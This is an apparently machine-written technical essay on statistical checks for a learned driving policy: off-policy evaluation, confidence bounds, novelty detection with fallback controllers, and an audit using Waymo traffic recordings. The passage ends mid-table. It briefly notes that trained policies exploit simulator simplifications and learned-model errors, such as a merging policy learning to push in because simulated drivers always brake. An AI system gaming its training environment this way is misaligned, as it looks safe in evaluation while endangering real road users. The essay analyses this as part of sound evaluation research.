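# Off-policy evaluation and external novelty detection as checks on a learned driving policy

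## The two checks and what they are meant to establish

A driving policy is a rule that maps what a vehicle observes to an action, such as a change of speed or steering angle. In reinforcement learning, a program finds such a rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting the rule to favour actions that bring more reward. The resulting rule is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters how it will drive, so engineers have to test it.

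Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a learned driving policy would perform, using recordings of another driver. External novelty detection runs a second model alongside the policy to detect situations unlike the training data. When that model raises an alarm, a simpler, more cautious fallback controller takes over.

### A car merging onto a motorway

In the example of a car merging from a slip road onto a motorway, the *state* at any moment is the position and speed of the car and of the vehicles around it. The *action* is the acceleration the car applies for the next fraction of a second. An *episode* is one attempt at the merge, from the top of the slip road until the car has joined the traffic, stopped or crashed. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, for example 10 for completing the merge, −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

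García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such problems in the standard way, as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state, and a reward function. The *value* of a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average over an episode:

V(π) = E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

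Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E_π is the average over the episodes that π would produce, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *target policy* is the new network whose value the engineers want to know. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded data, such as a few thousand human drivers on the same slip road.

Value is an average, so a policy that sometimes crashes can have a higher value than one that never does. With γ equal to 1, a policy that completes 999 of every 1,000 merges and crashes in the other has a value of 9.89. A policy that never crashes, but stops at the end of the slip road in 2 of every 100 attempts, has a lower value of 9.8. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger with the same structure. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the other of 310 + 2γ, so the first ranks higher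 under the ordinary criterion, although its worst outcome is 44 + 2γ and the second policy's return never falls below its average.

### Why the training score is not enough

By the end of training, the engineers already have the simulator score as an estimate of the policy's value. One reason to distrust it is that the simulator may differ from the road. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for small wheeled robots entirely in simulation and then ran it on physical ones. It worked on several kinds of robot, but they report a higher collision rate in the real world than in simulation. They attribute the gap to differences in the robot's shape, size and dynamics and in the physical properties of the workspace, and add that a robot trained among simulated crowds may have trouble with real pedestrians.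 Training can also widen the gap. García and Fernández note that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications. For example, a merging policy will learn to push in if simulated drivers always brake for it.

The reward may also leave out harms. The robots of Fan and colleagues earn 15 points for arriving and 2.5 for each metre of progress towards the goal. They lose 15 for a collision and a few points for turning sharply. The collision penalty is the same at any speed and applies only on contact, so a robot that passes another with a centimetre to spare is not penalised for the near miss. In the motorway example, a merge that forces the lorry behind to brake hard still earns the full 10 points. OPE has the same defect if it uses the same reward. An evaluator can rescore old recordings with a fuller reward, but only if the recordings include the relevant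 quantity, in this case how hard the lorry braked.

A policy can also encounter states that it never met in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a policy that has trained only among cooperative pedestrians and meets an uncooperative one. The network still outputs its best guess, which may depend on the pedestrian cooperating, and nothing in the output shows that this pedestrian differs from those in training. A merging policy has the same problem the first time it meets a driver who speeds up to close the gap.

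### An estimate before deployment, an alarm during driving

| | Off-policy evaluation | External novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before deployment | While the car drives |
| Data it needs | Recorded driving, with actions and rewards | Examples of familiar situations |
| Output | An estimate of the policy's value | An alarm, or none |
| Question | How well would this policy do on average? | Is this situation unlike the training data? |
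| Left open | Is the merge now under way safe? | Would the policy have coped? |

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) lets engineers compare a new policy with the existing driver without putting it on the road. One family of methods weights each recorded event by how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it (its importance weight). The result might be an estimated average value of 9.6 for the new policy, perhaps with an interval around it. Such an average is weak evidence about rare disasters. If crashes happen once in 100,000 merges, an archive of 10,000 merges has about a 90% chance of containing none.

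A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar the current situation is, and the fallback controller takes over when the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms in ordinary traffic, while a high one makes the detector miss new situations. Even a perfect score would measure only unfamiliarity, not whether the policy can handle the situation. A lorry in a colour absent from the training data may be harmless, and a short slip road in heavy traffic may be too difficult for the policy even if the training data contains many similar cases.

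The alarm's value also depends on the response it triggers. Lütjens and colleagues object that the switch to a safety controller is often abrupt, which makes driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. They also point out that stopping or slowing down is not always safe, for example on a highway. This is a serious problem for the merging car, since a fallback that brakes halfway down the slip road may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

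The difference in timing corresponds to a distinction in safety engineering between assurance at design time and at run time. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the safety case for an autonomous system, the documented argument that it is acceptably safe, needs both. Designers may describe the operating environment incompletely, or not know it at all, and the environment changes after deployment. If roadworks halve the length of the slip road in September, an OPE estimate made in June is of little use there, but a detector running in the car may detect the change.

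### Coverage and unfamiliarity

*Coverage* is the degree to which the recorded data contain the states the target policy would reach and the actions it would take in them. At minimum, in every state the target policy reaches, the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking each action the target policy might take. For example, if no recorded driver stopped at the end of the slip road, the recordings cannot show what happens to a car that does.

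Meeting the minimum is not enough either. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 merges, three of the drivers stopped, and the target policy would stop in one merge out of ten. The estimate for a tenth of the policy's behaviour is then based on three events. Adding 10,000 recordings of drivers who never stop would not improve that estimate.

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) means unlike the data used to train the policy or the detector. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two reference points for the term. One is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers claim that the system is safe, and the other is the model, which only approximates that domain. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign because it appears in very few training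 images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers configured the training. If a novelty detector compares new images with the training images, it will raise no alarm in this last case, because the sign resembles those images even though the model cannot recognise it.

Hodge and colleagues also describe covariate shift, a common source of unfamiliar inputs. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. One of their examples is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A stop sign still means stop after dark, but its pixels look different.

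Both checks therefore depend on whatever data were collected, and the two datasets may differ. If the archive of human merges contains no snow, OPE will still return an estimate, but it will only describe driving without snow. If the detector's training data also lack snow, a good detector will raise an alarm when it snows. But if those data include a few snowy days on which the policy drove badly, the detector may classify snow as familiar and raise no alarm. Neither check would then show that the policy cannot merge in snow.

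### Where the pairing comes from

The pairing of these two checks comes from the related-work section of a paper by Lütjens and colleagues, who write that many works use "off-policy evaluation or external novelty detection to verify the learned RL policy". Their three citations support this claim only in part.

The first, García and Fernández's survey, defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter, during learning, deployment or both. It sorts the methods into two families. One changes what the learner optimises, for example by maximising the worst-case return, penalising variance or imposing constraints. The other keeps the objective and changes how the learner explores, by using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Neither family includes off-policy evaluation. Where the survey describes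 learning a helicopter controller from recorded demonstrations, the last step is to test the policy by running it on the real system, which off-policy evaluation is supposed to postpone.

The survey does include methods closely related to novelty detection. In one, by García and Fernández themselves, the learner stores situations it has experienced safely. If the nearest stored case is further from the current state than a threshold θ, the learner treats the state as unknown and asks a teacher, which can be a person or a simple controller, to choose the action. The survey warns that a hard threshold may call the teacher too late. In a later version, the probability of taking the teacher's advice rises smoothly as the state becomes less familiar. These methods resemble a detector with a fallback controller, but they protect a learner while it explores rather than check a finished policy.

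The second citation is to the entire proceedings of the 2017 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Lütjens and colleagues describe the work they mean as setting a threshold on novelty and using supervised learning, that is, learning from labelled examples, to avoid static obstacles. This description fits a paper in that volume, Richter and Roy's *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017). Their camera-guided robot drives 50% faster than a safe baseline in familiar types of environment and reverts to its prior behaviour in novel ones. If this is the intended paper, it is a clear instance of external novelty detection, though its network was trained by supervised rather than reinforcement learning.

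The third citation, to Fan and colleagues, fits least well. Their robots switch between controllers according to distance. In open space, or when the goal is closer than the nearest obstacle, a conventional controller steers straight for the goal. Very close to an obstacle, a "safe policy" takes over, and in between, the learned policy drives. A robot therefore switches to the safe policy when it is close to an ordinary wall, but keeps using the learned policy when a strange object is at a middling distance. The safe policy also reuses the learned network. It divides the laser readings by 1.25, so that an obstacle a metre away registers as 80 centimetres away, and caps the resulting speed. If the network responds badly to an unfamiliar scene, the safe policy may well do so too. Fan and colleagues compared methods by running each one 50 times per scenario in simulation, and they also ran tests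 on physical robots. They observed the target policy directly, so they used no data from another driver.

The citations include one good example of novelty detection and some related work, but none supports the claim about off-policy evaluation, unless Lütjens and colleagues meant a different paper from the 2017 volume. People have tried both techniques on vehicles, but their sentence is poor evidence that using the two together was already common practice in 2018.

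### Reachability analysis as the formal alternative

"Verify" is also a strong word for either check, since an estimate can be wrong and a detector can miss a novel input. Reachability analysis aims at proof by computing every state a vehicle could reach within a given time, under stated limits on its dynamics and on what others can do. If none of those states is a collision, the vehicle is safe for that time, provided the limits hold.

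Lütjens and colleagues accept that this could supply safety bounds for a learned policy, but say the bounds would be too conservative among cooperative pedestrians. They do not explain why, but presumably it is because a guarantee must allow for every step a pedestrian could take. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds. On a busy campus path, circles of that radius around each pedestrian would leave a vehicle nowhere to go, although in practice people make way for it.

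García and Fernández report a similar complaint about learning methods that optimise for the worst case. They call such methods too restrictive for giving full weight to severe events that may never occur. They cite a test on a simulated cliff edge in which Chris Gaskett found a worst-case learner so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

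## Deciding from old data whether a new policy is safe to deploy

Engineers who cannot prove that a policy is safe can still ask for statistical evidence that it will do better than the controller already in use. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, turn this into a deployment rule. The current controller stays in charge until recorded data support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the new policy has a higher value. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, give a longer account of the rule and test it on more tasks. (Radi and Abdelwahed are the same person.)

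Two of the three tasks are small simulated control problems, and the third uses hospital records of patients with sepsis. None involves road driving, but the rule needs only recorded episodes with actions and rewards, so engineers could apply it to an archive of motorway merges.

### The deployment rule

A *trajectory* is the full record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards. Its *return* is the sum of those rewards, discounted if γ is below 1. The rule is a loop:

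1. Collect a batch of trajectories from the current controller.
2. Add a small part of the batch to a training set and train the new policy on it, without letting the policy act.
3. Use the rest of the batch to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value.
4. Deploy the policy if this bound is higher than the current controller's average return. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A 95% lower bound is calculated so that, if the whole procedure were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true value at least 95% of the time. Splitting the data matters because a policy can fit chance patterns in its training set, and would then look better on those trajectories than it really is.

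Step 4 compares a cautious bound for the new policy with a plain average for the old one, so the rule allows for sampling error in the new policy's estimate but not in the old policy's.

The method also needs the probability with which the current controller chose each recorded action. Abdelwahed and colleagues assume these probabilities are unknown, so they train a second network to imitate the recorded actions and use its probabilities instead. Radi and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution biases the estimate. There is no alternative with human drivers, because nobody can look up how likely a driver was to brake.

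### Reweighting recorded trajectories

The basic method for step 3 is importance sampling, which Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh described for reinforcement learning in 2000. Write β for the behaviour policy, π for the target policy and h for a trajectory of T steps. The probability that π produces h is

P_π(h) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

where p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state and the last factor describes how the world responds to an action. P_β(h) is the same product with β in place of π. If g(h) is the return, the value of the target policy is

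V(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) g(h) = Σ_h P_β(h) × [P_π(h) / P_β(h)] × g(h)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that β produces, which are the ones in the archive. In the ratio, the starting state and the world's responses cancel, leaving only the importance weight:

ρ(h) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

Trajectory importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by its weight and averages the results, (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(hᵢ) g(hᵢ). Suppose the recorded drivers brake at a certain point with probability 0.2 and the new policy would brake there with probability 0.4. A merge in which the driver braked then counts double, and one in which the driver did not counts three quarters (0.6/0.8). The engineers need no model of how other traffic behaves, because the probabilities of that behavior cancel out of the weight.

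The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, if the archive meets the minimum condition for coverage. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that if the archive doesn't meet this condition and returns are never negative, the estimate is too low on average, because it leaves out the trajectories that only π would produce.

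Per-decision importance sampling removes some unnecessary noise. The reward at step t cannot depend on actions taken later, so the weights of those actions only add variation. They average out exactly, because in any state

Σₐ β(a|s) × π(a|s)/β(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) = 1

Each reward therefore needs only the weights of the actions up to its own step:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρᵢ,₁:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

where ρᵢ,₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios in trajectory i. This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode. It does nothing for the motorway merge, where the only rewards come at the last step.

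Abdelwahed and colleagues use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This adds some bias but reduces the variance.

### How the information runs out

Importance weights multiply, so small differences between policies grow with the length of the episode. Suppose there are two actions, and in every state the behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5. The target policy picks the first with probability 0.658 and the second with 0.342. The weights for one step are 1.316 and 0.684. They average 1, and the average of their squares is

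0.5 × 1.316² + 0.5 × 0.684² ≈ 1.10

Over 80 steps, or eight seconds at ten decisions a second, the mean squared weight is this figure to the 80th power, about 2,030. (Rounding to 1.10 first gives 2,050.) A common rule of thumb estimates how many trajectories from the target policy would be equally informative by dividing the number of recorded trajectories by the mean squared weight. By this rule, 1,000 recorded trajectories are about as informative as half a trajectory from the target policy.

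This happens because the estimate depends almost entirely on a handful of recordings. A typical recorded episode contains each action 40 times and has a weight of 0.015. A typical episode under the target policy contains the first action about 53 times. Only two or three in every 1,000 recorded episodes contain it at least that often, and an episode with exactly 53 has a weight of about 74.

The same archive can evaluate a small change to the current driver much more reliably than a large one. If the target policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the mean squared weight is 1.01 per step and 2.2 over 80 steps, so the archive is worth about 450 trajectories. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses this relation in its confidence bound, which widens with the 2-Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The exponential of that divergence is the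 mean squared weight. Marginal importance sampling avoids the long product of per-step weights by weighting states and actions according to occupancy, the share of time each policy spends in them.

### Valid bounds and tight bounds

An estimate that depends on a few recordings needs a reliable margin of error. Thomas and colleagues proposed the first such margins for off-policy evaluation of sequential decisions, under the name high-confidence off-policy evaluation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), his dissertation from the same year, presents this as a new problem.

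Their starting point is the concentration inequality, a limit on how far the average of independent quantities is likely to stray from the true mean. In Hoeffding's version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ Xᵢ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here Xᵢ is the weighted return of trajectory i, and b is its largest possible value, with the smallest taken to be zero. The inequality holds for every distribution within that range, including one in which a single, extremely rare trajectory accounts for much of the mean. Because it allows for such cases, the bound is too loose to be useful with importance weights. In the two-action example, the largest possible weight is about 3.5 billion, for an episode that takes the first action 80 times. With 1,000 trajectories and returns scaled from 0 to 1, the 95% lower bound is about 134 million below the estimate.

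Thomas and colleagues found the same problem on a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a simulated car must swing back and forth in a valley to gather enough speed to climb out. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound on value |
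|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| The new bound of Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Their new bound replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Capping the returns cannot raise their mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original mean. The cap shrinks the range from billions to c, about 100 in this case. They choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, so that the choice does not invalidate the result.

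Even this bound needs a lot of data. In a simulator of online advertising built from a company's records, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million trajectories to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, and few driving archives gain trajectories at that rate.

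Bootstrapping gives a tighter bound by estimating the variation from the data. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the percentile bootstrap. They draw 2,000 samples from the test trajectories with replacement, so each sample repeats some trajectories and omits others. They estimate the policy's value on each sample, sort the 2,000 results and take the 100th from the bottom as the 95% lower bound.

Resampling cannot produce a trajectory that the archive does not contain. If the test set contains none of the rare trajectories with large weights, none of the 2,000 samples will contain one, and the spread will look smaller than it is. Abdelwahed and colleagues cite work by Ilya Kostrikov and Ofir Nachum showing that bootstrap intervals are correct given enough data and coverage. There is no general guarantee that the intervals are correct for a finite archive.

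Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a method "safe" if its error rate holds without extra assumptions and "semi-safe" if it relies on an assumption that is false but reasonable. They tested both kinds on artificial data from a skewed distribution, with 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The bound from their concentration inequality was never wrong, although the test allowed a 5% error rate. The error rate of a bootstrap corrected for skewness stayed near 5%. On Mountain Car, the concentration bound could support a better policy after 900 trajectories, and the bootstrap could do so after as few as 50. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also reports that the bootstrap needs about a tenth as much data.

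This is good evidence for the bootstrap, but not for every use of it. The artificial distribution was far less extreme than weights that can reach billions, and Abdelwahed and colleagues use the simpler percentile method, which does not correct for skewness. People accept the approximation because strict intervals rarely permit any decision. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also treats strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations.

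### What happened in the tests

The deployment tests used Mountain Car, a simulated task with no road or traffic. The car has three actions, its state is its position and velocity, and it loses a point at every step until it reaches the top. The recordings came from a partly trained controller that took a random action 30% of the time. In each of ten rounds, Abdelwahed and colleagues collected 300 trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for the test. They repeated the experiment 40 times and ran each new policy for 1,000 episodes in the simulator to find its true value.

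The study compared three estimators. The first was weighted importance sampling. The second, a model-based estimator, uses the recordings to learn a model of how the world responds to actions, then runs the new policy inside that model. The third, a weighted doubly robust estimator, combines importance weights with a learned model.

Two of the three training methods produced policies better than the recorded controller. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but the model-based and doubly robust estimators did. With Double DQN, one of the training methods, the new policy passed under both of these estimators in the fourth round. Averaged over all rounds, the gap between the bound and the true value was 49 points with weighted importance sampling, 8 with the model-based estimator and 6 with the doubly robust one. Importance sampling did best on policies trained to imitate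 the recorded controller, as expected from how its weights are calculated.

The second task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Each round used 500 trajectories, 100 for training and 400 for the test. Weighted importance sampling again failed to detect the improvement. The model-based bound was closest to the true value.

The learned models' success depends on how simple these environments are. On Mountain Car, the model had to predict only the next position and velocity, because the reward and the end of the episode follow from the state. Pendulum episodes have a fixed length. A model of a motorway merge would have to predict how other drivers respond, and a policy might exploit the model's errors just as it can exploit a simulator's.

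The sepsis data were a harder test. They cover 19,418 patients, of whom just over 9% died, with 38 measurements per state, 25 possible treatments and at most 19 steps. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the rest. The lower bound from weighted importance sampling did not exceed the clinicians' average, and the model-based bound showed no progress during training. The doubly robust bound rose and, on their reading, ended above the clinicians' average. Whether to deploy the policy therefore depended on the choice of estimator, and nobody could run the policy on patients to check which was right. Engineers with an archive of merges would face the same difficulty.

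Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted how often the Mountain Car bound was above the true value. This error rate stayed within the permitted 5% except in two cases, where it was slightly higher. But with 40 runs, a single error adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate. A method with a true error rate of 10% would stay within the limit, with two errors or fewer, in about 22% of such experiments. In one passage they call the 5% limit guaranteed, which conflicts with their description of the bootstrap as approximate.

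Repeated testing is a larger problem, because the 5% applies to one round and the loop continues until a policy passes. If ten successive policies are no better than the current controller, and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Applying the guarantee only to the last round, as Abdelwahed and colleagues advise, does not solve this, because the last round is the one in which a policy passed. In the sepsis study, they also reused the same test patients in all 20 rounds because they had too few to divide among the rounds.

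A standard correction, the union bound, divides the permitted error among the tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined error of at most 5%. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) proposes it for choosing among a fixed set of policies. The correction lowers the bound in every round, so the wait is longer.

All these calculations also assume that the policy will act in the same world that produced the recordings. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate if that world changes, and mention that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason.

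### Rare crashes

A sound bound on a policy's average return can still leave the outcome of the next merge uncertain. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) instead constructs an interval for the return of a single episode. The method uses conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from the errors of earlier predictions on separate data, and reweights those errors to suit the target policy. With exact weights, a 90% interval contains the new return at least 90% of the time, but when the weights are estimated, this guaranteed coverage falls by half their average absolute error. In tests on a simulated stock-keeping problem with episodes of 20 and 40 steps, the method's coverage stayed closer to 90% than that of a bootstrap method, whose performance fell quickly as the target policy diverged from the one that generated the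 data. For a merging car, however, a 90% interval can miss up to one merge in ten, and those merges could include all the crashes.

The basic limit on what crash-free data can prove is the same for every estimator. If a policy crashes with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest crash rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 merges without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

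In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to deaths. They calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With the American road safety agency's early estimate for 2024, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance falls to 250 million miles.

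Those miles are driven by the system under test, and a mile recorded from another driver gives less evidence about that system. In the two-action example, it would take about 20 million recorded merges to give as much evidence as 10,000 merges driven by the new policy.

A bound on average reward is a poor substitute for a bound on crashes. In the motorway example, a policy that crashes in a fraction p of merges and completes all the others has a value of 10 − 110p. A lower bound of 9.8 on its value limits the crash rate to about 1 in 550, which is far too high for a public road. To limit it to 1 in 100,000, the lower bound would have to reach 9.9989. A policy that never crashed but stopped at the end of the slip road once in 5,000 merges would fail that test, because its value is only 9.998. A heavier penalty for crashes would give them more weight in the average, but it would also widen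 the range of returns, which would widen the Hoeffding interval.

Mathematically, it is possible to leave the reward unchanged and bound the probability of a crash separately. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) used the proof-checking program HOL4 to verify that importance sampling is unbiased for any integrable function of the recorded history, including one that equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Their proof covers the method and a Hoeffding interval for expected return, but not the software an engineer would run or whether the data meet its assumptions.

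A weighted count of crashes is too low on average because it leaves out any crash that follows from an action no recorded driver took. It is safer to give each crash-free merge a score of 1 and each crash a score of 0, then compute a lower bound on the average score. Missing trajectories then lower the score, which makes the policy look less safe rather than safer. If the bound is 0.98, the crash rate is at most 2%. The policy would have to pass both this test and the one on value, with the permitted error divided between them.

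A separate bound ensures that good progress cannot compensate for crashes, but it does not supply the missing data. Engineers could also bound more frequent events, such as hard braking by the car behind or a gap of less than a second. An archive of ordinary driving may contain enough of these events for a useful estimate, but the engineers would also need evidence that a policy with fewer near misses has fewer crashes.

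## Auditing a driving policy with Waymo's recorded traffic

If an archive contains too little of what a new policy would do, engineers can run a few extra trials to fill the gaps. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose a method for choosing those trials. They tried it on two small simulated tasks and then on a learned driving policy, using recordings of human driving published by the robotaxi company Waymo.

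### The recordings, the policy and the score

Each recording in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers about nine seconds of traffic in 91 frames, a tenth of a second apart. It gives the position, heading and velocity of every tracked vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and the layout of the road. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's simulator, which uses the first second of a recording to set up the scene and then lets a program drive the car that made the recording. In the audit, each run lasts up to 80 steps, or eight seconds.

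The target policy is a neural network that sets the car's acceleration and steering at every step. Li and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours policies whose choices stay varied. They used a training program for Waymax that Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-Max*. The behaviour policy is the human driver. The dataset shows where the car went but not what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, so Li and colleagues work backwards. For each pair of frames, they compute the acceleration and steering that would carry a simplified car from one position to the next. (The simplification, called the bicycle model, merges each pair of wheels into one.)

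The reward is a penalty for every step at which the car is off the road or overlaps another object. In V-Max, each such violation subtracts 1 point and ends the run. V-Max also has a penalty for running a red light, but Li and colleagues don't mention it, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anything may have lost no points.

Later penalties count for less because γ is 0.9 and the car takes ten steps a second. A collision subtracts 0.35 points if it happens one second into the run, 0.12 after two seconds, 0.015 after four, and less than 0.001 in the last second. The policy's value therefore depends mainly on its first two or three seconds of driving.

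### Weighting moments instead of whole drives

Over an 80-step trajectory, the weights described in the previous section vary so much that even measuring their variance is difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes in which the variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance cannot fall as steps are added. The estimate fell because the simulation missed the rare episodes that account for most of the variance.

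*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes marginal importance sampling instead, which weights single moments by occupancy. For a run of H steps, with early steps counting for more, the target policy's share of time in each state-action pair is

d(s, a) = [(1 − γ)/(1 − γᴴ)] × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where t runs from 0 to H − 1. The factor in front makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's value is its average reward over this time, multiplied by the total weight of all the steps:

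V(π) = [(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)] × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

Let q(s, a) be the share of recorded time in the same pair. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the sum into an average over the recordings, in which each moment has the weight w = d/q. With n recordings, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ w(sₜ, aₜ) rₜ

If the target policy spends 2% of its time braking hard close behind another car, and the recorded drivers spent 1%, each recorded moment of that kind counts double, regardless of how the car got there. In the earlier example with two actions, if the actions do not affect which states come next, the mean squared weight stays at 1.10 however long the episode is, instead of reaching about 2,030 after 80 steps.

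The drawback is that engineers have to estimate the occupancies. They know how the target policy acts in a given state, but how often it reaches that state also depends on how the world responds. Those responses cancel out of trajectory weights but not out of weights based on occupancies. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, for a finite number of states, the error bound of one such estimator grows only polynomially with episode length.

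Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise in another way. It starts from a learned model's prediction of the value and uses the recordings to correct it. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted sum of future rewards after action a in state s, and V̂(s) the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions in that state. Working backwards from the end of a recording, the estimate at step t is

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

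where ρₜ is the importance weight for that single step. The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. If the model is accurate, the bracket averages zero and the weights have little to multiply. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. The estimate therefore needs only one of its two ingredients to be correct. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) shows what happens without this protection: a purely model-based estimate needs a correct value function, and a marginal importance sampling estimate needs correct ratios.

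Because Dₜ₊₁ is inside the bracket, the weights still multiply from step to step. Over 80 steps, a doubly robust estimate with a poor model can be as unstable as ordinary importance sampling.

### What the recordings never contain

Marginal importance sampling works only if q(s, a) is above zero wherever d(s, a) is. This support condition formalizes the minimum requirement for coverage. Suppose the target policy sometimes swerves onto the hard shoulder at high speed and no recorded driver ever did. The recordings would be the same whether the swerve was harmless or fatal, so no calculation on them can determine which it is, and another million recordings of the same drivers would not help. Evaluating the swerve requires a different kind of data or an assumption, such as that a swerve at high speed works like one at low speed.

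In this audit, a gap in support makes the policy look safer than it is, because every reward is zero or negative.

Poor coverage can cause the same problem even when support is above zero. One of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks is LunarLander, in which a small craft must land upright on a pad. Their target policy copies the recorded policy, except that close to the ground it fires a side engine at random a fifth of the time and drifts into positions that are rare in the recordings. The mean squared error of the estimate from recordings alone was 121 with 1,000 recordings, 124 with 2,000 and 156 with 5,000. Even the smallest of these figures corresponds to a typical error of 11, compared with a true value of about 14.

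### Measuring the mismatch

To decide where new trials would help most, Li and colleagues measure how badly the data fit the target policy:

Ψ(q) = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

This is the mean squared weight from the previous section, calculated for single moments instead of trajectories. If the data match the target policy exactly, every term is d²/d = d, and the total is 1. Any mismatch raises the total, and Ψ is infinite if the target policy uses a pair that the data never contain.

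Suppose one group of similar situations and actions, or *cell*, takes up 10% of the target policy's time but only 0.1% of the recorded time. Its contribution is 0.1²/0.001 = 10, ten times the total under perfect matching. Suppose also that all other driving forms a second cell, and that the engineers add 50 trials to 1,000 recordings of the same length. They could let the target policy drive, so that 10% of the trial time falls in the first cell, or design trials that spend 20% of their time there.

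| Data | Share of data in the cell | Cell's contribution | Total Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recordings | 0.10% | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| The same, plus 50 runs of the target policy | 0.57% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| The same, plus 50 designed trials | 1.05% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

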